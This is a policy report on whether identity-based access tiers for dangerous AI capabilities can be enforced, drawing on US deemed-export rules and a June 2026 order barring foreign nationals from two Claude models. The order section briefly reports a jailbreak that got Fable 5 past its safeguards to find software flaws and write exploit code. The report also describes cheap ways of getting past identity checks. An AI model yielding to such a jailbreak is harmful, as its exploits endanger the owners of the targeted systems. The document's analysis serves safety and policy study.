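# Can identity-based access tiers for dangerous AI capabilities be enforced?

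## What identity-based access is and what enforcing it requires

An identity-based access tier is a level of access to an AI model's capabilities that depends on what users can show about who they are. The company that runs the model, or a government that regulates the company, reserves a capability for certain people based on their nationality, location, employer, profession or a similar attribute. Such tiers mostly concern dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The standard example is finding flaws in software. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that defenders find and patch weaknesses with the same skill that attackers use to find them.

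OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how users at different levels of access receive different answers to the same request. The request is for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows an attack works, for CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in a common toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user gets a refusal and an offer of harmless substitutes, such as a scanner for affected versions. A user whom OpenAI has approved for defensive security work gets the exploit, instructions, and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. If the approved user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live machine at a named address, it declines. The model will do this only for users in the top tier, which OpenAI reserves for specialised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

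OpenAI adds that it trained the top-tier model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary one. A good deal of the protection therefore depends on knowing who is asking. But an identity check verifies only the person, not who owns the machine being tested or whether that owner has agreed to the test.

### What a document can prove

The attributes on which a provider might sort its users differ a great deal in how well anyone can prove them.

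| Attribute | Usual evidence | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | Passport | A second nationality; a right of residence, such as US permanent residence, that changes the person's legal position |
| Location | Network address, billing address, phone number | Where the person actually is, since a relay server can change the apparent location |
| Company ownership | Company registers, shareholder filings | Who stands behind a holding company or a nominee |
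| Employer | Work email, a call to the company | Whether the person still works there next month, and whether the employer knows of the use |
| Profession | Publications, conference talks, membership of a professional group | Nearly everything in security research, which has no general licence to practise |
| Security clearance | Confirmation from the government that granted it | What the holder has done since the last review |

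An ordinary identity check yields less than the table might suggest. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard, lists the core facts that a checker should collect: name, date of birth, an address and a government identifier such as a passport or driver's licence number. Nationality, employer and profession are not on the list, though a provider may add them. Someone can therefore pass the check honestly while the provider learns nothing about the attribute its access rule depends on.

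Identity documents do not show what a person intends to do, so checkers compare people's stated plans with what else is known about them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that customers who rent computing power declare their line of business and intended workloads, and that the provider compare the declaration with official records. For the riskiest biological AI tools, Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, suggest looking at grant documents and contacting a colleague who knows the project. These checks establish that a legitimate purpose exists but cannot rule out a second purpose alongside it.

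### The five steps

Whatever attribute the rule uses, enforcing it takes five steps, each of which can fail separately: establishing identity, deciding eligibility, tying the account to the person, monitoring what the account does, and revoking access when something goes wrong.

Temoshok and colleagues describe three steps for establishing identity. A checker collects enough evidence to single out one real person, confirms that the evidence is genuine and matches reliable records, and then confirms that the document belongs to the applicant. Their standard has three levels of assurance. The lowest is meant to limit automated mass enrolment and invented identities, the middle one adds protection against basic forgery and stolen documents, and the highest requires a trained agent to meet the applicant on site and record a biometric such as a fingerprint or face. The check fails when somebody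 passes as somebody else, and the materials for doing this can be cheap. The trade publication SC Media reports a survey of 25 underground markets in which a package of identity scans and matching selfies, good enough for first-line checks at banks and cryptocurrency platforms, cost as little as $30. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes face-swapping software that fraudsters use to open accounts under synthetic identities.

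Someone must also decide whether a correctly identified person is eligible for the tier, a decision that Temoshok and colleagues expressly leave outside their standard. Carter and Butchello's checks become stricter as the tool's risk rises, starting with an institutional email address, then government identification and evidence of belonging to the scientific community, then project plans. They concede that the outcome depends on the good-faith judgment of whoever decides. That person can mistakenly admit a front company with a tidy website or reject a real researcher at a new and poor institution. Carter and Butchello regard the exclusion of such researchers as a persistent bias, particularly against users in the Global South.

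The provider then has to make sure that only the approved person uses the account. It does this by tying the account to a password, phone or physical key that only that person should have. OpenAI has required individual members of its security programme to use a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic key protected by a physical device, since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This stops a thief who tricks a user out of a password, but it does little to stop a user from lending out the device or passing other people's requests through the account. People can also avoid the identity check by buying an account that has already passed it. SC Media reports prices of $200 to $400 for a verified cryptocurrency account.

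Accounts need monitoring after approval because users can change their behaviour. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), which proposes bank-style customer checks for biological design tools, argues that identity checks without monitoring miss gradual misuse, while monitoring without identity checks leaves nobody to hold responsible. In its example, a vaccine researcher who generates sequences resembling influenza proteins triggers an alert, and a reviewer clears it. The same sequences call for a closer look if the user had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes. Monitoring fails if it misses misuse or raises so many false alarms that reviewers stop reading them. It looks harder in software security, where a penetration tester and an attacker may type identical requests and differ only in whether the target's owner has agreed.

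Feldman and colleagues treat revocation as the main sanction. Because a banned user can move to a competing platform, they propose that providers share lists of the people they have excluded. Such a list works only as well as the next provider's identity check, since a banned user may sign up under a new name. Revocation also doesn't disable an exploit the user has already obtained. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on steering AI security tools towards defenders, suggests that access could also lapse unless the provider revalidates it, or end when the approved task is done. This would catch people who have changed jobs rather than broken the rules.

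### Hosted and downloadable models

The five steps require the provider to stand between the user and the model, as it does with a hosted model. Users reach a hosted model through an application or an API, the channel through which software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers and receives answers. Every request is tied to an account. With an open-weight model, the provider no longer stands in between, because the developer publishes the weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, and users can download and run the model "on their own computers" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

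Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that the developer of a hosted model can update safety filters, cut off a user, monitor use, or shut the whole system down. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also describes the loss of monitoring, since no central point remains for observing what people do with the model or to whom they pass it on.

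A developer can still check people's identity and eligibility before they download a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends this for some advanced models, with access limited to credentialed researchers, as in medical data repositories. After the download, however, the developer can no longer monitor use through an account or revoke access, and has to rely on a licence agreement. *Beyond the Binary* expresses little confidence in licences, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite terms that prohibited it. Carter and Butchello's tiers in effect compensate for the lack of later checks by making the first one stricter. For the riskiest biological tools, an API user needs a reason for access, whereas someone who wants the full model needs a specific project that requires it.

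Open-weight models also limit what a gate on a hosted model can achieve, because a user whom one provider turns away may be able to download a model that is nearly as good. Epoch AI (2026) measured that gap in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If the gap holds, even a perfectly enforced tier for hacking skills would delay people outside it from getting equivalent capabilities by about half a year.

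### Three opponents

Whether an access check works depends on who is trying to get past it. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, distinguishes five grades of attacker in its work on the theft of model weights, which Zhang summarises. In ascending order, they are amateurs; professional opportunists; criminal syndicates and insiders; routine operations by the most cyber-capable institutions; and those institutions' top-priority operations. For access checks, three groups are enough: casual misusers, organised criminal groups, and states or rival laboratories.

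Casual misusers act out of a grudge or curiosity, and they have little money and a reputation to lose. Having to show a passport may deter them, even if the check is mediocre, because they will expect to be traceable.

A criminal group treats getting past an identity check as a business expense, so even an imperfect check can deter it if getting past costs more than the access is worth, counting the accounts lost to bans. RAND's "professional opportunist", who ranks below a syndicate, is one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. At the prices SC Media reports, $10,000 would buy 25 to 50 verified cryptocurrency accounts. An account in a vetted security programme should cost more, and whether such a programme works depends largely on how much more.

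States and rival laboratories can often satisfy the rule on paper with genuine credentials. A state issues real passports, and it can recruit someone with a real degree and job or set up a company that does real business. An identity check can then work as designed and still admit the wrong person. A rival laboratory may want ordinary answers in bulk to train its own model, which is known as distillation, rather than any single dangerous answer. Neither depends wholly on gaining access. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that adversaries may use open-weight models, steal an advanced model or develop their own.

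Developers have written their risk policies mostly with weaker attackers in mind. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' thresholds for cyber risk focus on help to low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum partly defends this by saying that such groups may gain less from the tools at first, but it grants that they could do the greatest harm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes its own proposal to check how customers use computing power as one layer of enforcement rather than a main safeguard against the most determined adversaries.

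### What "enforced" means

No access rule stops everyone, so calling a rule enforced or unenforced without further detail says little. Five tests make the word more exact.

- Who is wrongly admitted? These are the people whom the check should stop and does not.
- Who is wrongly excluded? These are the people for whom the tier exists and who cannot get in.
- How soon does the provider notice a breach? An hour and six months are very different failures, since an intruder keeps whatever the model has produced in the meantime.
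- What does evasion cost, in money, time and risk of exposure, compared with what the access is worth to the evader?
- What does compliance cost the provider and its honest users?

Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. A provider that demands publications and a known employer will admit fewer impostors but turn away more independent researchers. The burden of compliance also limits who can run a tier. Carter and Butchello doubt that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could keep up even simple registration consistently. The number of people wrongly admitted is the hardest figure to obtain, because a provider sees only those it has caught, and a low number may mean a good check or poor monitoring. The open-market price of evasion is therefore sometimes better evidence than the provider's own figures. Results against one kind of opponent also don't carry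 over to another, since a rule can be well enforced against casual misusers and hardly at all against a state.

### The two alternatives

A provider that doubts its ability to tell users apart can instead restrict the capability for everyone, by limiting what the model will do or can do. Usually this means training the model to refuse, or adding classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Such a capability-level restriction requires no identity checks, and a stolen identity doesn't help anyone get around it. But because the capabilities are dual-use, a block on exploits stops defenders as well as attackers. Feldman and colleagues argue that in biology, this approach also requires judging whether a given design is dangerous, which current systems cannot do reliably. This is their main reason for checking the user instead. In April 2026, OpenAI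 also moved toward verifying users in software security. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as less restriction on what models can do and more verification of who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The two approaches are easy to combine, and OpenAI still blocks approved defenders from using its models to steal credentials or deploy malware.

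The other alternative is blanket withdrawal, which makes a model unavailable to all outside users, before or after release. This removes the need to check outside accounts and the risk of admitting the wrong outsiders, but it also excludes everyone outside who has a legitimate use. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders who go without such tools become steadily more exposed to adversaries who have obtained similar ones elsewhere.

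## Deemed-export rules in companies and universities

The United States has for decades used nationality to decide who may see certain technology, and most of these decisions happen in ordinary workplaces. The Export Administration Regulations restrict companies' exports of products, software and know-how that have both military and civilian uses. They also apply inside the country. A company that needs a licence to send a chip design to Pakistan generally also needs one to show the design to a Pakistani engineer in its Texas office. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the regulations treat showing the engineer the design as exporting it to Pakistan.

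The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences. Its *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the rule by saying that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working beside someone in a laboratory or on a production floor.

### The definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* currently defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the recipe for a manufacturing step. Source code is a program as programmers write and read it. The definition leaves out object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, so a company may be free to let a foreign employee run a program even when it has to withhold the source code from that employee.

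A conversation, an email or a look at a machine can be a release if it reveals the technology or source code. Sharing a password can also require a licence if the person sharing it knows that doing so will release controlled material.

The statutory definition of a foreign person, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covers any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a group that includes refugees and people granted asylum. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) added the term to its regulations as part of a general revision of definitions. The term is narrower than "foreign national" in everyday speech, since a Russian citizen with a US green card is not a foreign person. An employer can show that employee anything it could show a US-born colleague. The term covers almost everyone else, including tourists, students, airline crews and diplomats.

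An employer needs a licence to release technology to a foreign person only if it would need one to export the same technology to that person's country. The regulations determine that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department's separate rules for arms are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that they treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds permanent residence or has ever held citizenship.

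Two exemptions remove a great deal of material from control. One covers technology or software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website counts as publishing, and so does sending a manuscript to a journal that may print it. Some encryption software and ready-to-use computer files for making guns remain controlled even when they are online.

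The other exemption covers fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have not agreed to secrecy for commercial or security reasons. A sponsor may read a paper before publication to check that it does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets, but the exemption lapses if the university lets the sponsor restrict publication more broadly. The exemption also does not cover controlled technology that someone brings into the laboratory for the research. A professor can therefore discuss results freely with a foreign student but may still need a licence to hand over a manufacturer's confidential specifications for the equipment.

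### An engineer with two passports

Suppose an engineer with Pakistani and Canadian citizenship joins a US chip firm on a work visa. If the firm's technology needs a licence for Pakistan but not for Canada, the firm's obligations depend on which citizenship the engineer acquired more recently.

| The engineer's status | How the regulations treat a release in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Pakistani citizen only | An export to Pakistan, which needs a licence |
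| Pakistani citizen who later gained permanent residence in Canada | An export to Canada, which needs none |
| Pakistani by birth, later also Canadian | An export to Canada, which needs none |
| Canadian by birth, later also Pakistani | An export to Pakistan, which needs a licence |
| Any of these, after receiving a US green card | Not a deemed export |

Two engineers with the same two passports can thus get opposite results under the rule. A passport's issue date does not show when its holder became a citizen, so the firm has to ask. The rule is easy to apply once the firm knows the facts, but it is a rough guide to loyalty. Someone who wanted to collect technology for Pakistan would become easier to employ by first acquiring Canadian residence. The Bureau has some room to respond to this, because employers can ask it to decide when a person's status is uncertain, such as when there are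 signs of involvement with a missile programme. It then considers the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

An employer must first establish whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List, then whether exporting it to the employee's country requires a licence and whether any exception applies, according to *Export Controls* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. If the engineer is the Canadian who later became Pakistani, the firm has to apply for a licence.

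The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) require the firm to submit copies of the engineer's passport, visa and work authorisation, along with a résumé. The résumé must give the engineer's place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residence outside the United States, all degrees and jobs in chronological order, publications, and any military service with dates and rank. The firm must explain any gap in education or employment. It must also state the address where the release will happen and what the engineer will do with the technology, and "for research purposes" is not a sufficient answer. Each application may name only one foreign person, and the Bureau returns any that lists more.

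The Defense Department then reviews technical and intelligence concerns, the State and Energy Departments review the cases that Commerce refers to them, and the FBI checks its records when Commerce asks. The Bureau's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. The wait can matter to someone with a start date. According to industry figures reported in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Transport Topics article, ordinary export licences for chips took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The average for all licences in fiscal 2023 was 38 days.

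A licence covers only the technology it names, so the firm also needs a technology control plan to keep the engineer from everything else. The Bureau looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and self-evaluation in the plan. In the example, the firm might license the engineer for one family of chips and keep the files for a more advanced family in a directory that the engineer's account cannot open. It would hold design reviews for the advanced chips in a room that the engineer's badge does not unlock, and tell colleagues what they may not discuss at lunch. The computer system can enforce the directory restriction, but the firm has to rely on colleagues to remember what they may not discuss.

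After approval, the engineer signs a statement accepting the terms. The approval ends if the engineer's visa or work authorisation does. The firm reports every year whether the engineer's job or immigration status has changed, but according to the Bureau's guidelines, firms often report "no change" when the documents have expired.

### Who holds a licence, and who checks

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), Commerce approved 822 deemed-export applications and rejected three in fiscal 2001. The low refusal rate might mean that employers apply only for people they expect Commerce to approve. It also reflects heavy reliance on conditions, which Commerce attached to almost every licence. Some conditions barred the employee from using a high-performance computer unmonitored, for example, or from seeing technical data on advanced microprocessors. Defense Department officials told GAO that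 in many cases these conditions were critical to their willingness to recommend approval.

For years nobody regularly checked whether employers complied with the conditions of their deemed-export licences. Commerce Department officials told GAO in 2002 that staff did not regularly visit firms because they had competing priorities and limited resources, and because some conditions were inherently difficult to enforce. The department's inspector general found the same in 2004 and concluded that companies kept receiving licences whether or not they had complied with earlier ones. Commerce set up a monitoring programme in fiscal 2006 and dropped it after fiscal 2007, but it kept including a statement in licences that it would monitor compliance.

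The larger uncertainty concerns people whose employers never applied for a licence. Between fiscal 2004 and 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million specialty-occupation visas in high-technology fields for nationals of 13 "countries of concern". Over the same period, Commerce licensed releases to 3,178 people from those countries, equal to 0.3% of the number of visas. Commerce thought this proportion was about right because roughly the same share of ordinary exports needs a licence. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two ratios should match, which seems a fair objection. Many of the visa holders worked with technology that needed no licence, so the visa figure is not a count of violations.

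The breakdown by country is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nationals of one country received about 818,000 of the visas, and licences covered 444 of them. For another country the figures were about 149,000 and 2,184, a rate about 27 times higher. Either differences in what each country's nationals may see without a licence or employers' ignorance of the rules could explain much of the gap. GAO recommended sampling visa holders to establish how many of their employers should have applied for licences. It later closed the recommendation as not implemented because Commerce had never made the assessment. The system has therefore run for decades without an estimate of how many people it wrongly admits.

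Commerce had once searched for such cases more actively. In fiscal 2001, it screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad and referred some 160 cases to its field offices, though it could not readily track their outcomes. In fiscal 2009, it screened 150 applications and referred one. Officials said that working from leads and intelligence produced better investigations, but they gave GAO no documents to support this.

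Officials and most of the 33 organisations that GAO interviewed said that many small and medium-sized companies, especially in biotechnology, did not know that deemed-export licences existed. Commerce planned to reach about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008 but reached roughly 11% of them.

Even an employer that knows the rules may misread them. Between August 2008 and December 2009, the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, applied for 37 licences for foreign scientists in its secure laboratories. Commerce approved 28, returned nine, and then told the agency orally that it had not needed any. The confusion came from the definition of "use" technology. Commerce applies the term only to information that covers all six of installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing a machine. Teaching a scientist only how to operate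 the equipment therefore did not require a licence.

According to GAO's follow-up, Commerce has since started a programme to monitor licence conditions and now uses immigration data in its enforcement screening. But GAO adds that Commerce may still be contacting the wrong employers and screening the wrong data, because no risk assessment guides either activity.

Decisions on individual applications look sounder than the supervision around them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) audited how the Bureau handles exports to China. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, the auditors reviewed 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found no approval that violated the regulations.

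When the US government imposed new controls on advanced chips and chipmaking technology in October 2022, it deliberately left deemed exports out of the licence requirement, even though these were among the technologies it most wanted to keep from China. A firm that needed a licence to send such technology to China did not need one under those controls to show it to a Chinese national in California. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned in October 2023 that this exclusion created a significant risk of the technology reaching China.

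### Universities

Deemed-export rules are harder to enforce in universities than in companies, because universities have many foreign members and a habit of openness. GAO examined universities in 2006 and criticised the responsible government departments for not having fully assessed the risk. In *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006), the Federation of American Scientists found the negative tone surprising, since the investigation had identified no violations and no researchers who had misapplied the law. The complaint is reasonable, but an inquiry into policies and guidance would not necessarily find someone who was hiding a release.

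GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) concluded that government guidance did not address the issues most relevant to universities. It also found gaps at some universities in risk assessment, training, internal audits and compliance manuals. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) reported that the United States had more than two million foreign students and scholars, and that Commerce was choosing which universities to contact without analysing which were most at risk. Commerce responded by picking 20 universities and assigning an agent to each. In September 2024, it arranged to review its risk factors every year. GAO has closed all eight of its recommendations as implemented.

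Choosing 20 universities is a sensible use of a small staff. It also means that the fundamental-research exemption and the university's own compliance office almost entirely determine which technology most foreign students can access.

### Penalties

Penalties have been rare and mostly small. From fiscal 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releases to foreign nationals, an average of roughly $164,000. GAO describes the most serious cases without naming the companies. In one group of criminal cases, a company and two individuals released controlled technology to nationals of a single country without a licence. They received fines of $517,000 and lost their export privileges for 20 years. Another company received the largest fine in a deemed-export case, $560,000, for releasing technical data to a national of the same country.

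Officials told GAO that there were few cases partly because it was hard to prove that a violator had acted wilfully, which a criminal conviction requires. A conversation between colleagues leaves no customs record, and an employer can often claim it was confused about the rules.

The best-known university case arose under the State Department's arms rules. In 2008 a federal jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of offences that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force project on drones. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. One such prison sentence probably gives scientists more reason to do the required paperwork than a series of corporate fines.

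### When employers exclude too many people

Hiring only US citizens for sensitive work to avoid breaking export rules is usually illegal. The export regulations take their list of protected individuals from 8 U.S.C. 1324b, a section of immigration law whose main purpose is to stop employers discriminating by citizenship against those same people. The section makes an exception where another law requires citizenship, but the export rules do not require it. They let permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum see the technology without a licence, and they let an employer apply for a licence for anyone else. The Bureau states in its FAQs that the regulations neither prohibit nor regulate the hiring of foreign nationals.

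The Justice Department has pursued employers for citizenship discrimination, including several that were trying to comply with export law. The law firm Clifford Chance agreed in 2018 to pay $132,000 after it misunderstood the arms rules and kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a document-review project. Honda Aircraft agreed in 2019 to pay $44,626 over job advertisements that limited applicants by citizenship. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 because its export check required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport, although their green cards already exempted them from the rule.

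The sums are of the same order as many deemed-export fines, so an employer can't protect itself just by being stricter. It has to sort people correctly. That means asking about status for export purposes separately from checking the right to work, and asking only the people whose answer matters. Asking everyone for a passport and turning away anyone with a foreign one would be simpler, but it would shut out millions of people whom the export rules treat the same as citizens.

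### The encryption downloads of the 1990s

The government has also tried to apply export rules to the general public over the internet. In the 1990s, it treated strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as a military technology. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption from the arms rules to the Commerce Department's regulations but kept it under export controls. American companies and universities could give the software to people in the United States and Canada without a licence, and they wanted to do so by download.

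According to *Exporting in Cyberspace*, by the American law firm WilmerHale, making encryption software available on a site that people abroad could reach legally counted as an export unless the distributor took "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". The rules accepted light precautions. The distributor's system had to check that the requesting computer's network address was in the permitted territory, show a notice about export controls, and have the user confirm that they understood it.

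Of the five steps of enforcement, this system had an eligibility check, almost no identity check before it, and none of the later steps. An address gives some evidence of where a computer is but none of who is using it, so the check admitted a foreign student in Boston and rejected an American on holiday in Paris. Anyone who passed could email the file abroad, and one person doing so was enough to defeat the control. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered PGP, an email-encryption program, to people in the United States and Canada from 1994, and it soon appeared on servers in Europe.

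Encryption source code could also be exported lawfully as a printed book. The regulations did not control printed books and still don't, although the same code on a disk is controlled. In 1997 PGP's makers published the source code of a new version on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released a working international edition.

In January 2000 the government freed retail encryption products and unrestricted source code from the screening requirement. Section 734.17 of the regulations still requires screening for certain more sensitive encryption products. The distributor must check whether requests from outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom come from a foreign government's internet address, such as one ending in ".gov" or ".mil". The user must still see a notice and declare that the software is not for a government. An official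 who downloads it at home and falsely declares that it is not for a government will get through. The screening began as an attempt to keep the software within North America, but it now mainly puts foreign governments on notice and makes officials responsible if they lie.

### What a workplace has that a public service lacks

The deemed-export system is workable for its own purpose largely because it relies on employers. An employer already holds a foreign engineer's work papers and employment history, sees the engineer most days, controls which files and rooms the engineer can enter, and can withdraw access quickly. Engineers who break the rules risk losing their jobs and visas. Companies risk fines, and they also have a commercial reason to be careful because the technology is often their own trade secret. Commerce officials cited that incentive when GAO questioned them in 2011, although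 the department's enforcement staff said that many smaller employers had no means of protecting sensitive technology.

The rules for foreign companies that hold US technology depend even more explicitly on a long working relationship. Such a company can show controlled material to some employees from third countries without a separate licence, but only if they are permanent and regular employees, meaning people employed for at least a year or contractors on similar terms. Under one version of the exemption, the company must screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties, a residence or a salary there. The regulation states that nationality alone does not prohibit access, but that such contacts raise a presumption of risk. An employer can look into these contacts over months, whereas a website operator can do little more than ask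 users about them.

A public AI service starts with almost none of this. Its provider may know a user's email address and payment card, but it has no employment history to check for gaps and no colleagues of the user who would notice odd behaviour. It can do little to a user in another country beyond closing the account. Its commercial incentives also differ, because a chip firm loses something when its design leaks, whereas an AI company earns money from each additional user, at least until the misuse becomes public or a rival starts copying the model.

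The Bureau processed nearly 38,000 licence applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023. If an AI service had a million foreign users who each needed an application, the Bureau would take about 26 years to process them at that rate. A nationality rule on that scale has to rely on a general permission, an automated check or a ban. The encryption distributors used an automated check by location.

Business customers are the most promising exception. An AI company could sell access to a chip firm and let the firm decide which of its employees may use the model. The firm would follow a control plan and be liable for mistakes. This would restore most of the conditions that help deemed-export rules work. The AI company would depend on the customer's diligence, and the audits suggest that a large defence contractor would be more diligent than a biotechnology start-up unaware of the rule.

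It is also uncertain whether using an AI model remotely counts as an export under deemed-export law. That law developed around know-how and source code that one person reveals to another, and someone who prompts a model on a remote server may see neither. This became a practical question in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing two of its models.

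## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

Anthropic, a US company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June, Anthropic was already limiting access to Mythos 5 by identity and using automated filters to prevent misuse of Fable 5.

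### From release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. It is unclear how the researchers' findings reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, declined to confirm this at a House hearing in July and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

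The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since the government may have approved the model before it knew of the jailbreak.

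At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, to stop sales to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic did not single out any customer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

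The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. That night the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

### Why a rule for some users removed the models for all

Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". In terms of the five steps of enforcement, Anthropic could not establish who its users were, so it could not decide who was eligible.

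The order covered foreign persons inside the United States as well as use from abroad, which made a partial shutdown harder. If it had covered only use from abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign network addresses, much as encryption distributors did in the 1990s. Such a block is crude but quick to set up. It would have missed foreign persons inside the United States, because their network addresses look the same as those of their American neighbours.

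The penalties also made a rough check unattractive. Anthropic risked prosecution if it wrongly admitted a foreign user, whereas it would lose money and goodwill if it wrongly excluded an American. The company described its model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million of them were foreign, a check that stopped 99% of those users would still have let in a million. Anthropic also couldn't realistically apply for a licence for each person, because the Bureau would have needed decades to process the applications.

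More notice would have helped some customers much more than others. A few extra days would have made almost no difference for individuals, because Anthropic would still have had to close the models to everyone and readmit people as they proved their status with a US passport, a green card or proof of asylum. An ordinary driving licence does not generally prove citizenship, and many Americans have no passport. With several months to prepare, the company might have kept the models running for a minority of its American users, but it would still have had trouble stopping them from submitting other people's requests.

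Given a few weeks, Anthropic could have required business customers by contract to restrict the models to eligible employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), similarly advised companies to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Such a restriction works for an engineering firm whose own staff use Claude, but less well for a company that builds Claude into a product, which would also have to establish its customers' nationality.

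Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. Anthropic would have needed each of them to check its customers, and some of those customers would have had to check their own users. Restoring access also took longer through these services. On 30 June, Anthropic promised access through its own services the next day, but for the three cloud platforms it promised only to move as quickly as possible.

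Advance notice would probably have made the most difference for Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen the model's few users itself, so within days it could have asked each of its American partners whether they could keep foreign staff off the model. Checking its own employees' nationality would have been even easier, because it held their immigration papers.

### Whom the letter covered

Sources differ on whether the order applied to US permanent residents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a ban on "any foreign national", which in ordinary speech would include them. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists "non-citizen Anthropic employees" among those affected, which would also include them.

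The letter's wording supports the opposite reading. Lutnick wrote "foreign person", which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies as the term defined in the export regulations. As in the deemed-export rules, that term excludes permanent residents as well as citizens. Rozenshtein likewise describes the employees a control on the models could reach as neither citizens nor permanent residents. The quoted letter is better evidence than a company's paraphrase written within hours of receiving it, so the nationality rule almost certainly did not cover a green-card holder in Texas.

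During the shutdown the difference had little effect on customers, since none had access. But any Anthropic check based only on citizenship would have turned away permanent residents whom the order allowed. The Justice Department has pursued employers for the same mistake.

The letter was also broader than a ban on foreign nationals. The words "any destination worldwide" refer to location, so if using a model from abroad counts as exporting it, an American citizen on a business trip to Toronto needed a licence too.

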